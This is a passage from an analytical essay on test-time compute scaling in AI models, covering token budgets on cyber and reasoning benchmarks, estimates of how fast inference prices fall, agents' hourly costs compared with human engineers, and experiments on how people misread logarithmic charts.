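AISI illustrates the relation with round figures: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures don't fit the exponent well. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so with an exponent of 1, if a week-long task takes a billion tokens, a one-minute task takes more than 400,000. Going from one thousand tokens to one billion would need an exponent of nearly 1.8, and long tasks would then take far more tokens per hour of work than short ones. AISI had not yet published the underlying analysis, so the exponent itself deserves some caution.

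Using only the successful run with the fewest tokens leaves out failed attempts and longer successes. It also leaves out every task that would have needed more tokens than the budget allowed, and those tasks are likely to be long. Both omissions could make long tasks appear to need fewer tokens than they do for a user who wants a dependable result.

AISI also estimated an 80% time horizon, the length of cyber task that a model completes four times out of five. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The budget grew twentyfold but the horizon only sevenfold, so the budget per hour of horizon rose from 1.25 million tokens to about 3.6 million.

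If that relation is a power law, each tenfold increase in the budget multiplies the horizon by about 4.5, and tokens grow as the 1.5th power of task length. That is steeper than the 0.7 to 1.0 for the cheapest successes, as one would expect if the budget must also cover mistakes and recoveries. It is still much milder than an exponential. The same set of attempts can thus give a straight line on a log-x chart when the vertical axis shows success rate and a curve that bends upward when it shows task length. (The budget is also only a limit. Easy tasks finish early, so average spending rises by less than a factor of 20.)

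The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models from the past year, AISI found that the horizon trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon took eight months to double at the smaller budget, it would take five months at the larger one.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) attributes some of the growth in reasoning models' token use to larger tasks, for which a person would also charge more. Only the rest, which raises the models' cost relative to human cost, could make them too expensive to use, and the article argues that most recent progress probably doesn't depend on it. AISI's exponents suggest how to separate the two kinds of growth, but they cover only software and cyber tasks.

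### Plateaus that may be too expensive to find

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (2026), a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues that single benchmark numbers hide trends that matter for both capability and safety. He wants evaluators to publish curves of performance against compute, and he wants developers' safety frameworks to account for realistic use at high compute. METR (2026) takes a similar view in a note on metrics. The note describes every model and every person by a function s(x), the score reached with expenditure x, and argues that a metric has to take this function into account if returns to spending are high.

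Publishing the whole curve up to its plateau may be too expensive, though. AISI's cyber attempts cost about $10 each on average with a cap of 50 million tokens, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. All ten models were still improving at that cap. If costs rose in proportion to the cap, the same tests would cost about $35,500 per model at ten times the cap and $355,000 at a hundred times, and the curve might still not have flattened.

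AISI and Irregular suggest a cheaper stopping point, the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for any success, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens mainly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. The budget that minimizes it can be far below the one at which the success rate plateaus. If every attempt used its whole budget and the success rate rose from zero in a straight line on a logarithmic budget axis, the cost per success would be lowest at only 2.7 times the budget where the line begins. With a slope of 30 points per tenfold increase in budget, the success rate there would be 13%. If attempts stop as soon as they succeed, the lowest-cost budget is larger, but it is still a poor guide to what a determined user could achieve.

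Researchers have also expected plateaus that did not appear. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, Joel Becker recalls METR's work on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research problems. The team thought the problems were far too hard for 2024 models such as o1-preview, and when the first charts showed steady improvement, they all expected the curves to flatten soon. There even seemed to be a slight levelling between 12 and 20 samples, but with more data the curve never quite flattened.

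That chart counted independent samples, as Becker explains in a footnote. A single attempt that ran for longer typically plateaued on a logarithmic time axis. The team could get around this with a program that starts fresh attempts and keeps the best result, because RE-Bench shows the agent its score as it works. The episode is good evidence against trusting intuition about where a curve will bend, but weaker evidence that one agent's results keep improving as it works longer.

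Becker suspects that other benchmarks also test models with too little compute. On PostTrainBench, where agents have ten hours to improve a language model, several models stopped after two to four hours on average. Longer runs tended to score higher, though this may be partly because better agents keep working for longer. On WeirdML, agents spend at most a few dollars on tasks that would take a person a few hours. Becker expects recent models to do much better with larger budgets, but he reports no tests of this.

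### A comparison across many models

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), which examines whether test-time compute could make a proposed legal limit on training compute ineffective. Ruiloba Portilla used public data from Artificial Analysis on four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each benchmark, he sorted the runs by token use into eight bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale, then averaged the ten best scores in each band.

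The averages rose and then levelled off. He found the same pattern when he repeated the analysis for each half-year of model releases, with the whole curve moving up from one period to the next. The best-scoring model's token use mostly grew, except on the long-document test. In most periods, the model that used the most tokens did not have the best score.

For each half-year, he fitted a straight line to scores against the logarithm of tokens, leaving out runs that used more tokens than the best run and scored lower. From one half-year to the next, the slope fell consistently on AIME but went up and down on the other benchmarks.

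He also compared gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b at low and high effort. The larger model, trained with about nine times the compute, scored higher on every benchmark. Its slope was 5.15 times as steep as the smaller model's on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model had the steeper slope on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The larger model's slope tended to be steeper on harder benchmarks. However, each slope is based on only two points, and the ratio between the slopes becomes very large when the smaller model barely improves.

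Models trained with more compute needed fewer tokens to reach the same score. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 operations used 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, compared with 111,300 for models trained with ten times as much compute. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Either way, he concludes that extra thinking can replace some training, up to a limit.

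### Why the two designs can disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what "diminishing returns" means. Ruiloba Portilla means falling gains per additional token, which occur along any rising straight line on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis. AISI's cyber curves have diminishing returns in this sense, even though they show no plateau. McFadyen and colleagues use the term only for a curve that is nearly flat on the logarithmic axis. Ruiloba Portilla's text describes his slopes as gains per token, but his methods appendix shows that they too are gains per tenfold increase in tokens.

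Ruiloba Portilla also claims that scores stop rising, but his study's design could produce that pattern even if no model had reached a limit. AISI followed one model at a time as its budget grew, while he averaged different models, each of which largely determined its own response length at a given setting. Suppose three models each gain 20 points whenever their own token use increases tenfold. The first uses 1,000 tokens per question and scores 50%, the second uses 10,000 and scores 65%, and the third, a weaker but wordier model, uses 100,000 and also scores 65%. A line through the three points rises and then goes flat, although each model would still improve with more tokens. The first would score 70% with 10,000 tokens.

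Averaging the ten best runs in each token band can itself bend the curve, because the ten best are the top quarter of a band with 40 runs but all of a band with ten. If few models use very many tokens, the average for the last band will fall for that reason alone. Mixing models can also bias the curve in the other direction. Newer models tend to be better and to use more tokens, so a line drawn through old and new models together will be steeper than the curve of any one of them.

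The two studies barely overlap in the amount of compute, either. The 1.6 million tokens for GPQA Diamond came to about 8,000 for each of the benchmark's 198 questions. McFadyen and colleagues allowed between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, including input, and most of their benchmarks let the model use tools. Ruiloba Portilla's data come mainly from questions with short answers, and he notes that they do not cover repeated sampling. A plateau on such questions is compatible with steady gains on hacking or programming tasks.

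Humanity's Last Exam is the only benchmark in both studies, and their results on it are closer than their headline findings suggest. Newer models scored higher in both studies, but neither found a clear change in slope from older models to newer ones. McFadyen and colleagues report a rank correlation of only 0.07 between slope and release date. They did find steeper slopes in newer models on TerminalBench and FrontierMath (0.60 on each) and on the cyber tasks (0.94), but Ruiloba Portilla's analysis over time included none of these.

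## What each gain costs in money, and how fast that cost falls

A chart with dollars on a logarithmic horizontal axis uses the prices of a single day. If the price of every token then halves, the whole curve moves left by about 0.3 of a tenfold step and keeps its shape. A gain that nobody would pay for today may be cheap in a few years, so how serious a problem exponential costs are depends partly on how fast prices fall.

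### A forecast that later results can test

In his January 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord estimated how long the o3 preview's high score on ARC-AGI-1 would stay uneconomic. The high setting had cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. Epoch AI estimated at the time that each year better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3, and compute became about 1.4 times cheaper. Ord multiplied the two to get a roughly fourfold fall in cost each year, which would close the thousandfold gap in five years (4^5 is 1,024).

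He concluded that OpenAI had given a glimpse of what would be affordable in 2030. His best guess was that AI systems would beat the preview's score at human-level cost in less than six years, but he was confident it would take years.

It took about 14 months. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 at the same token price as its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, according to Intelligibberish's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Doubles Reasoning Performance, Retakes Benchmark Crown* (2026). ARC Prize verified that the model scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.52 per puzzle, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. That cost is about a sixth of what Ord allowed for a person, and the score is about as high as people's. The two people who tried the benchmark's original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

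The size of the fall depends on which estimate of the preview's cost one starts from.

| Estimate for the o3 preview's high setting (87.5%) | Cost per puzzle | Multiple of Gemini 3.1 Pro's $0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's round figure, January 2025 | $3,000 | 5,800 |
| ARC Prize, January 2025 | $3,400 | 6,500 |
| ARC Prize, March 2025 (since dropped) | up to $30,000 | 58,000 |
| ARC Prize, December 2025 | $4,560 | 8,800 |

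If the price fell fourfold a year, a 6,500-fold drop would take more than six years, and after 14 months the price would have fallen only to about $675. The price for this benchmark fell much faster than Ord forecast on any of these estimates.

The size of the fall depends on which o3 setting is the starting point. The preview's low setting scored 75.7% for $20, or $26 at the revised price, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat that score too, at a cost 38 to 50 times lower. Measured from the high setting, which made 1,024 attempts at every puzzle, the fall between the same two models on the same dates is several thousand times. Most of that larger fall comes from starting at the high setting, so it would be a mistake to treat thousands of times a year as a normal rate.

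A forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), compares Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75% at $0.493 per puzzle, with the o3 preview at $200. That $200 was the March price, which ARC Prize abandoned a month later. Using the revised price of $26, the cost fell by a factor of 53 over those 11 months, rather than 406. The same post lists Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview at 87.5% for a presumed $44.26. If that is right, the high setting's score still cost about 15 times Ord's human price in November, but less than a fifth of the human price by February.

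Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 23 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro at almost the same cost per puzzle, so it sits almost directly above the older model on the chart. Google made a given score much cheaper to reach by selling a better model at the same token price.

These are list prices, which don't measure what a developer spends to run a model. A company may sell below cost to win customers or charge a large margin, so prices can fall faster or slower than the amount of computation used. Developers have also heavily targeted ARC-AGI-1, and any of them could train on its public puzzles, as OpenAI did.

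Results on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor, suggest that the improvement isn't limited to one set of puzzles. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.96 per puzzle, compared with 31.1% for its predecessor. But developers have good reason to target that benchmark too.

By July 2026 there was little left to gain on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% at both high and maximum effort, at a slightly higher cost than earlier leaders. The start of this price history may be missing from ARC Prize's current charts, because its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and the o3 preview's high run on 100 puzzles comes to $456,000 at the revised price.

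### Estimates of the general rate

In studies of many models, estimates of how much prices fall each year range from less than twofold to more than seventyfold. The estimates differ mainly because the studies hold different things fixed.

The simplest way to measure how fast the cost falls is to track the price per token. Epoch AI tracked how the price of reaching set performance levels on six benchmarks fell over three years. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. Across all the levels, the price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, with a median of 50. The fastest declines came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI is unsure whether they will persist.

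Price per token is misleading when newer models use many more tokens per question, so Ruiloba Portilla multiplied each model's token price by the number of tokens it needed to complete the whole Artificial Analysis index. He then tracked the cheapest model that met each of several score thresholds. The cost of meeting a threshold fell by a median factor of 73 per year.

That median depends heavily on which thresholds are included and how they are weighted. When he weighted the thresholds by the precision of their trends, the answer became 32,000 times a year. When he excluded the threshold of 20 index points, it became 27. The early o1, which was expensive per token and used many tokens, had made the trend at that threshold extremely steep. As with the o3 preview, measured costs fall steeply when the first model to succeed was very expensive to run.

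Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also priced whole benchmark runs, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They fitted

log(price of a run) = β0 + β1 · (transformed score) + β2 · time

where the transformed score is the logit, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β2 gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. Their main results use only the best buys, meaning models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

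| Benchmark | Yearly fall, best buys | 90% interval | Best buys among open models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 times | 3.8 times |
| AIME-style mathematics | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 times | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 | – | 1.6 times |

They summarise this as a fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The interval for SWE-bench Verified includes 1, so those data are compatible with no fall.

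Open models matter here because any company can host them, which keeps their prices close to the cost of running them. After dividing out the improvement in hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms. Hardware contributes a factor of about 1.4, and much of the rest may come from competition reducing profit margins. Ord had used the same two factors in his forecast, and his fourfold rate is close to the 4.6 and 4.7 for open models. That general rate was reasonable, but he was wrong to apply it to a single very expensive run.

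Their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's partly because they account for the number of tokens used as well as the price per token. They also leave out the early period, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and include almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The rate of decline also depends on the score required. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with only 1.7 for the lowest band.

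A newer estimate from Epoch AI lies between these. Emberson and Roodman (2026) find that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. For each date, they use the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget that reaches that level. Epoch AI repeated the figure in a September 2026 newsletter article on AI getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology.

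The slowest estimate comes from an index of the whole market. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined more than 21,000 posted prices with a capability scale fitted to 64 benchmarks to estimate how the token price changed at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, it fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. This is slower than other estimates partly because the index includes models that buyers looking for the lowest price would ignore. But even the lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell only about 37% a year. Among models above the top quartile, the lowest price fell 57% a year. This pattern is consistent with the slow falls that Gundlach and colleagues found for modest scores.

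Zhu has withdrawn a result on the price per completed task that appeared in an earlier version of the paper. Artificial Analysis had measured each model's token use only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to all the earlier months. One version of the per-task index rises over time and another falls, and every interval includes zero. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold estimate.

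Zhu's index fell unevenly. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall at all from January to July 2026. Models already on sale barely changed in price. As with the two Gemini models, the price of capability fell when a better model arrived at a similar price.

### From a price fall to points on the chart

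A yearly price fall converts into points in one step. If the price of a given score falls by a factor f each year, and the curve keeps its shape, then a customer who goes on spending the same amount gains

points per year = b · log10(f)

where b is the slope. With a slope of 30 and a tenfold fall, the gain is 30 points a year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Points a year, slope 30 | Points a year, slope 10 |
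|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Token price, whole market | 1.67 | 7 | 2 |
| Forethought (Ord's assumption) | Compute for a given result | 4 | 18 | 6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark run, best buys | 5 to 10 | 21 to 30 | 7 to 10 |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest route to a given level | 13 | 33 | 11 |
| Epoch AI | Token price, median | 50 | 51 | 17 |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Run of a whole index, median | 73 | 56 | 19 |

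The highest estimate is 44 times the lowest, but the gains in points differ by a factor of only eight. Because points rise with the logarithm of compute, extra compute adds disappointingly few points, and disagreements about prices matter less. The two rows for token prices are a less reliable guide to points, because a customer whose new model writes five times as many tokens gets only a fifth of the benefit of a lower token price.

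Most customers at the frontier have not kept their spending constant. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, while a fixed score became 5 to 10 times cheaper. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 30 points, a customer who triples spending while prices fall tenfold gains 44 points, 30 from cheaper compute and 14 from higher spending.

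The share of progress that came from spending varied by benchmark. Among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, holding the cost of a run fixed cut the yearly gain by about half (from 1.30 to 0.68 on the logit scale). The cut was only 15% for AIME-style mathematics and 19% for SWE-bench Verified. For the seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond, controlling for cost made no difference. Seven models are too few to separate the effect of cost from that of time, so the estimate of about half is reasonable for the best-value models but uncertain for the record-setting ones.

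The newest few points can be expensive even within a single month. In early 2026, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, the open model GLM-5 scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index for $547, while GPT-5.2 at its highest effort scored 51 for $2,304. One more point cost four times as much, although part of that difference is simply what each company charges. (Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored both.)

### Are agents becoming more expensive per hour of work?

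Benchmark scores stop at 100%, but the length of task that an agent can do has no such limit, and METR's measurements show it growing exponentially. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord examined whether the cost is growing even faster. If tasks get three times longer each year and cost three times as much, agents stay equally competitive with people. If the cost rises faster than the length, Ord compares the record results to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible but not what is practical.

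Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the price of attempting a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the time a person would need for that task. He couldn't calculate this from METR's total spending, because METR runs each agent until its performance has levelled off, and sometimes far beyond that point. He instead used a METR chart that plots time horizon against cost on logarithmic axes for several agents and for human engineers.

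On such a chart, each constant hourly cost is a straight line with a slope of 1. An agent's "sweet spot" is the point where its curve touches the leftmost of these lines, which marks its lowest hourly cost. Beyond that point, the horizon grows more slowly than the cost. Ord places the "saturation point" where a 10% increase in cost lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

| Worker | Cheapest hourly cost | Hourly cost elsewhere on the curve |
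|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.40 | – |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its plateau begins |
| GPT-5 | – | $13 for 45-minute tasks, $120 for two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350 for 1.5-hour tasks |
| Human engineer | $120 | roughly constant |

GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task, at a 50% success rate. The longer task costs about 25 times as much but is only 2.7 times as long, so in this range cost grows roughly as the cube of task length.

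Agents with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord takes this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical use to lag further and further behind METR's headline trend.

He acknowledges weaknesses in this evidence. The chart has few models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a correlation. METR's prices for the OpenAI models seem to have been estimates that drew on the cost of o1, and the true costs could be several times lower. In a later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars, those models are closer to the rest. The release dates also give little support to a rising trend, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and Grok 4 (2025) have the same cheapest rate.

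Another problem is that some of the curves stay flat and then jump at the very end, because METR's agent did not give an answer until the last available moment. An agent told in advance that its budget was small might have answered sooner. The curves may therefore understate how well agents can perform on small budgets, which would push the sweet spots towards higher costs.

In an article for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes costs that rise because agents do larger tasks from costs that rise relative to what a person would charge for the same work. He would use the term "inference scaling" only for the second kind.

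To tell them apart, he suggests plotting the time horizon on the vertical axis and the cost ratio, the agent's cost divided by a person's, on the horizontal axis. A new model that can do longer tasks at the same ratio moves straight up, and developers can repeat that kind of gain without the agent's cost ever reaching human wages. A model that can do longer tasks only at higher ratios moves up and to the right, and developers can't keep making gains that way for long.

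He suspects most progress in 2025 was of the repeatable kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used much more compute relative to human cost. His charts help clarify the question, but they can't answer it because they use invented data.

Greenblatt and Ord describe similar cost curves. Greenblatt expects an agent's cost to grow in proportion to task length at first, and then much faster. Ord reads METR's curves as even more favourable in the early stretch, where the horizon grows faster than the cost. For the later stretch, Greenblatt gives the example of a domain where doubling the horizon takes eight times the compute. This cubic relation is almost the same as GPT-5's between 45 minutes and two hours. They disagree about which part of the curve recent progress came from, and a plot of METR's cost ratios by release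 date would do much to settle that.

Existing evidence partly supports each of them. On GPQA Diamond, controlling for cost removed half of the progress among the best buys, which supports Ord's view, but it removed much less on mathematics and programming. In AISI's cyber tests, the time horizon grew about 60% as fast with a cap of 2.5 million tokens as with 50 million, so the larger budget accounted for less than half of the pace.

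Falling prices also limit how long a high hourly cost lasts. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI estimates that costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, o3's $350 an hour would fall to the human rate of $120 in six to eight months, and an agent a hundred times too expensive would match the human rate in two to three years. Epoch AI adds that the decline might slow, because much of it comes from distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Distilled models do especially well on benchmarks but seem more brittle elsewhere, and below some size a model may be too small to be a capable agent.

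### When the last few points are worth buying

A straight line on a log-x chart leads to a simple rule for spending. Suppose that a right answer is worth V dollars, a wrong one is worth nothing, and b is the slope as a fraction (0.30 for 30 points). The user should add compute until another dollar raises the expected value by only a dollar, which happens at

best spending per question = V · b / ln 10

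This amount is 13% of the value of a right answer if the slope is 30 points, and 2% if it is the 5 points that o1 and the o3 preview gained from repeated attempts. The formula does not include the price of compute, so when compute gets cheaper, a user on the straight part of the curve should spend the same amount and get a better score.

By this rule, if solving a puzzle is worth $3 and the slope is 30, it is worth spending about 39 cents on compute per puzzle. The o3 preview's high setting cost $3,380 more per puzzle than the low one and solved 12 more puzzles in every hundred, so each additional solution cost about $28,600. That expense made sense for a demonstration, but no one would pay that much just to get puzzles solved.

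A developer pays for training once, while longer thinking adds to the cost of each answer. Suppose a developer can gain ten points either by spending $10 million on further training or by letting the model think longer, at an extra 2 cents per answer. The two cost the same at 500 million answers. Training is therefore cheaper for a model that will answer billions of questions, but a customer with a few thousand hard questions is better off paying for longer thinking. The customer can also use longer thinking only on the questions that need it.

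Some answers, such as proofs, need to be found only once, so the compute used to find them is a one-off cost even though it is test-time compute. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five AI systems on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for interest and difficulty from 652 open problems. A system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

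Each system had one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). Its attempts cost at most $20,400 in total, or $10,200 per solution with the failures included. Whether that is a good price depends on the problem, but a few weeks of a mathematician's time could easily cost as much, with no guarantee of a proof.

By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI. This doesn't establish what a larger budget would achieve, because the count includes solutions found without AI. The most impressive AI results in mathematics have come from inside the companies, and Epoch AI notes that they have disclosed little about how they got them. A company that reports only its successes may leave out the cost of many failed attempts. The requirement to write proofs in Lean also adds work that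 an ordinary mathematician would skip, so the 3% may understate what $300 can buy. The official runs all use the same budget, so they don't measure how the share of problems solved changes with spending, which a buyer would need to know before offering $3,000 per problem.

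## How readers have understood the charts

A chart with a logarithmic compute axis could mislead people even if every point on it is accurate. The evidence on whether that happened comes from experiments in which people read logarithmic charts and from what people wrote about the o1 and o3 charts at the time.

### Experiments with logarithmic charts

Many people saw logarithmic charts during the COVID-19 pandemic, and several research groups tested how people read them. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, surveyed 2,074 US residents in April 2020. Everyone saw the same data on total US COVID-19 deaths, but about half, chosen at random, saw it with a logarithmic vertical axis. Participants first answered questions about their worries and policy preferences, then said whether deaths had risen more from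 March 31 to April 6 or from April 6 to April 12. They also answered a similar question about an invented disease and forecast total US COVID-19 deaths a week ahead.

| Result | Ordinary axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right week for the real deaths | 84% | 41% |
| Right answer for the invented disease | 92% | 10% |
| Forecast inside a statistical model's 95% range | 41% | 30% |
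| Forecast outside the model's 99% range | 53% | 64% |
| Average forecast (54,256 people had in fact died) | 63,429 | 71,250 |

(The second, third and fourth rows follow from the regression coefficients in the paper.)

On the first question, the logarithmic group did worse than chance at choosing between the two weeks. More people died in the second week, but deaths grew by a larger factor in the first, so the line climbs more steeply there on a logarithmic axis. Many readers apparently mistook the height of each climb for the number of deaths. The logarithmic group was about as confident as the other group, according to the team's summary, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020).

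A commenter on that summary objected that the questions were all about change over a single week, which is easy to judge by eye on an ordinary chart. The commenter suggested that questions about whether the spread was slowing, or about the total four weeks ahead, might have favoured the logarithmic chart. The team replied that it couldn't rule this out, and a later experiment supports the commenter. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) found that a logarithmic axis helped people predict growth. When people had to compare two curves and say how each would continue, about 40% of those with an ordinary axis chose wrongly. However, about 90% of people with an ordinary axis could describe the data correctly, while those with a logarithmic axis often misread the small tick marks as evenly spaced.

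It is less clear whether the scale also changes attitudes. For *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020. One group saw a chart of cases with an ordinary vertical axis, another saw one with a logarithmic axis, and a third saw no chart. The three groups supported the instruction to stay at home about equally, and expected about the same wait before nearly everyone could go back to work. Sevi and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds or seen both kinds of chart. Support was also so high (54% gave it 10 out of 10) that a chart could hardly have raised it.

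Romano and colleagues reported the opposite, that the scale changed worry and policy preferences, but their two groups hardly differed in a simple comparison. The p-values (the probability of a difference at least that large if the scale had no effect) ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 for closing businesses, wearing masks, paying a tax for masks and the date of reopening. For worry, the p-value was 0.08. Most of the reported effects became statistically significant only after the team controlled for other variables, including how well people had understood the chart. The scale had itself changed that understanding, and controlling for something the treatment changed can create a difference between groups that random assignment had made comparable. The study is therefore weak evidence that the scale affects attitudes, and its simple comparisons largely agree with the Canadian result.

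Ryan and Evers (2021) did find such effects in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*. According to the abstract of their preprint, *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, people who saw logarithmic charts considered COVID-19 less dangerous and were less supportive of policies against it. Education reduced these effects but did not remove them. Together, the studies provide good evidence that a logarithmic axis makes some questions much harder to answer, but mixed evidence that it changes which policies people support.

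People who work with data also make these mistakes. *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (Menge, MacPherson and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey completed by 623 members of the Ecological Society of America. Respondents read charts of animal populations at different distances from the edge of a habitat, drawn with either two ordinary axes or two logarithmic ones. On an overall measure, 93% read the ordinary charts correctly, compared with 56% for the logarithmic ones.

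In one question, the ecologists asked whether a population changed at an accelerating, constant or decelerating rate, which is particularly close to what a reader has to judge on a compute chart. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2017) presented early results from the same survey at a conference, in *Log(arithms) are confusing, but we consume them like a band of beavers*. In those results, 91% answered the question correctly with an ordinary scale and 30% with a logarithmic one.

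### From pandemic charts to compute charts

None of these experiments tested compute charts, so their results apply to them only by inference. The pandemic charts had a logarithmic vertical axis and ordinary dates along the bottom, and the ecologists' charts had two logarithmic axes. No published experiment appears to have tested charts where only the horizontal axis is logarithmic. In *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!* (2018), Menge, who led the ecologists' study, explains that his team left out charts with a single logarithmic axis because robust results required testing only a few factors. He recalls reviewing a paper by "brilliant authors" who had misread the linear-log graph central to their own work. If he uses that term as Ord does, the graph's horizontal axis was the logarithmic one, but this is a single anecdote.

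Readers of a compute chart who make the mistake that Romano and colleagues found, treating logarithmic distances as ordinary ones, will assume that equal steps to the right mean equal additions of compute. On the chart of the invented model from the first section, the climb from 70% to 80% is as wide as the climb from 20% to 30% but takes about 46 times as much additional compute. Researchers could test for this mistake directly by showing people the same scores on logarithmic and ordinary axes, with and without numbers, and asking how much more compute the next ten points would take.

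### What people wrote about o1 and o3

ARC Prize read the o1 chart correctly on September 13, 2024, the day after OpenAI's announcement, explaining that "with exponentially increasing compute, accuracy goes up linearly." It also noted that Greenblatt had found the same relation with a much cruder method. He had GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each ARC-AGI puzzle and checked them against the examples, scoring 43%.

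A widely read primer on o1, posted online in late 2024, was far more enthusiastic. It described test-time scaling as a new set of scaling laws and concluded that this "removes one of the last hard barriers to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The primer also addressed the cost, repeating an argument by OpenAI's Noam Brown that a typical query costs about a cent, while some problems would be worth millions of dollars to solve, which leaves room for eight tenfold increases in compute. But at the slope Ord estimates for o1, a little over three tenfold increases would raise a benchmark score from 0% to 100%, and the chart doesn't show what the other five would achieve. One commenter doubted that even a quadrillion times more thinking would let o1 beat the final boss of the video game Minecraft.

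An early 2025 essay on reasoning models said that o1 could think 100 times longer than normal and get "linear increases in accuracy" on coding problems. A reader objected that the gains were only logarithmic because the horizontal axis was logarithmic. The author agreed but wrote that linear gains need "logarithmic increases of compute", which is also wrong, as the increases have to be exponential. The mistake doesn't seem to have inflated the author's expectations much, since the author added in the same reply that test-time compute isn't especially explosive and mainly brings more advanced capabilities forward by a year or two.

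In his Forethought essay of January 21, 2025, Ord wrote that he had seen "many people getting excited due to misreading the results," but he did not name them or estimate their number. He also thought most people had concluded from the December chart that o3 was much better than o1, although the two were never tested at the same cost. Later comparisons partly supported that conclusion, since o3 needed fewer tokens for the same score. In June 2025, Ord noted that newer ARC-AGI charts allowed like-for-like comparisons, and estimated that the cost of a given performance had fallen about fiftyfold since o1-preview.

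Other readers understood the axis correctly. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post from early 2025, describes o1's accuracy as rising at a constant rate with the logarithm of test-time compute. The post also reports that when OpenAI announced o3, the forecast date for "strong AGI" on Metaculus moved up by about a year, to mid-2031, and a similar forecast on Manifold, a prediction market, moved from 2030 to 2029. The Metaculus date had been drifting between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023, so a one-year shift was not unusual.

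Even a large jump in those forecasts would not have shown that the axis caused it, because OpenAI announced record scores in programming, mathematics and science at the same time. The written record shows that particular people misread the charts, but not how common such misreadings were or whether they affected forecasts or investment.

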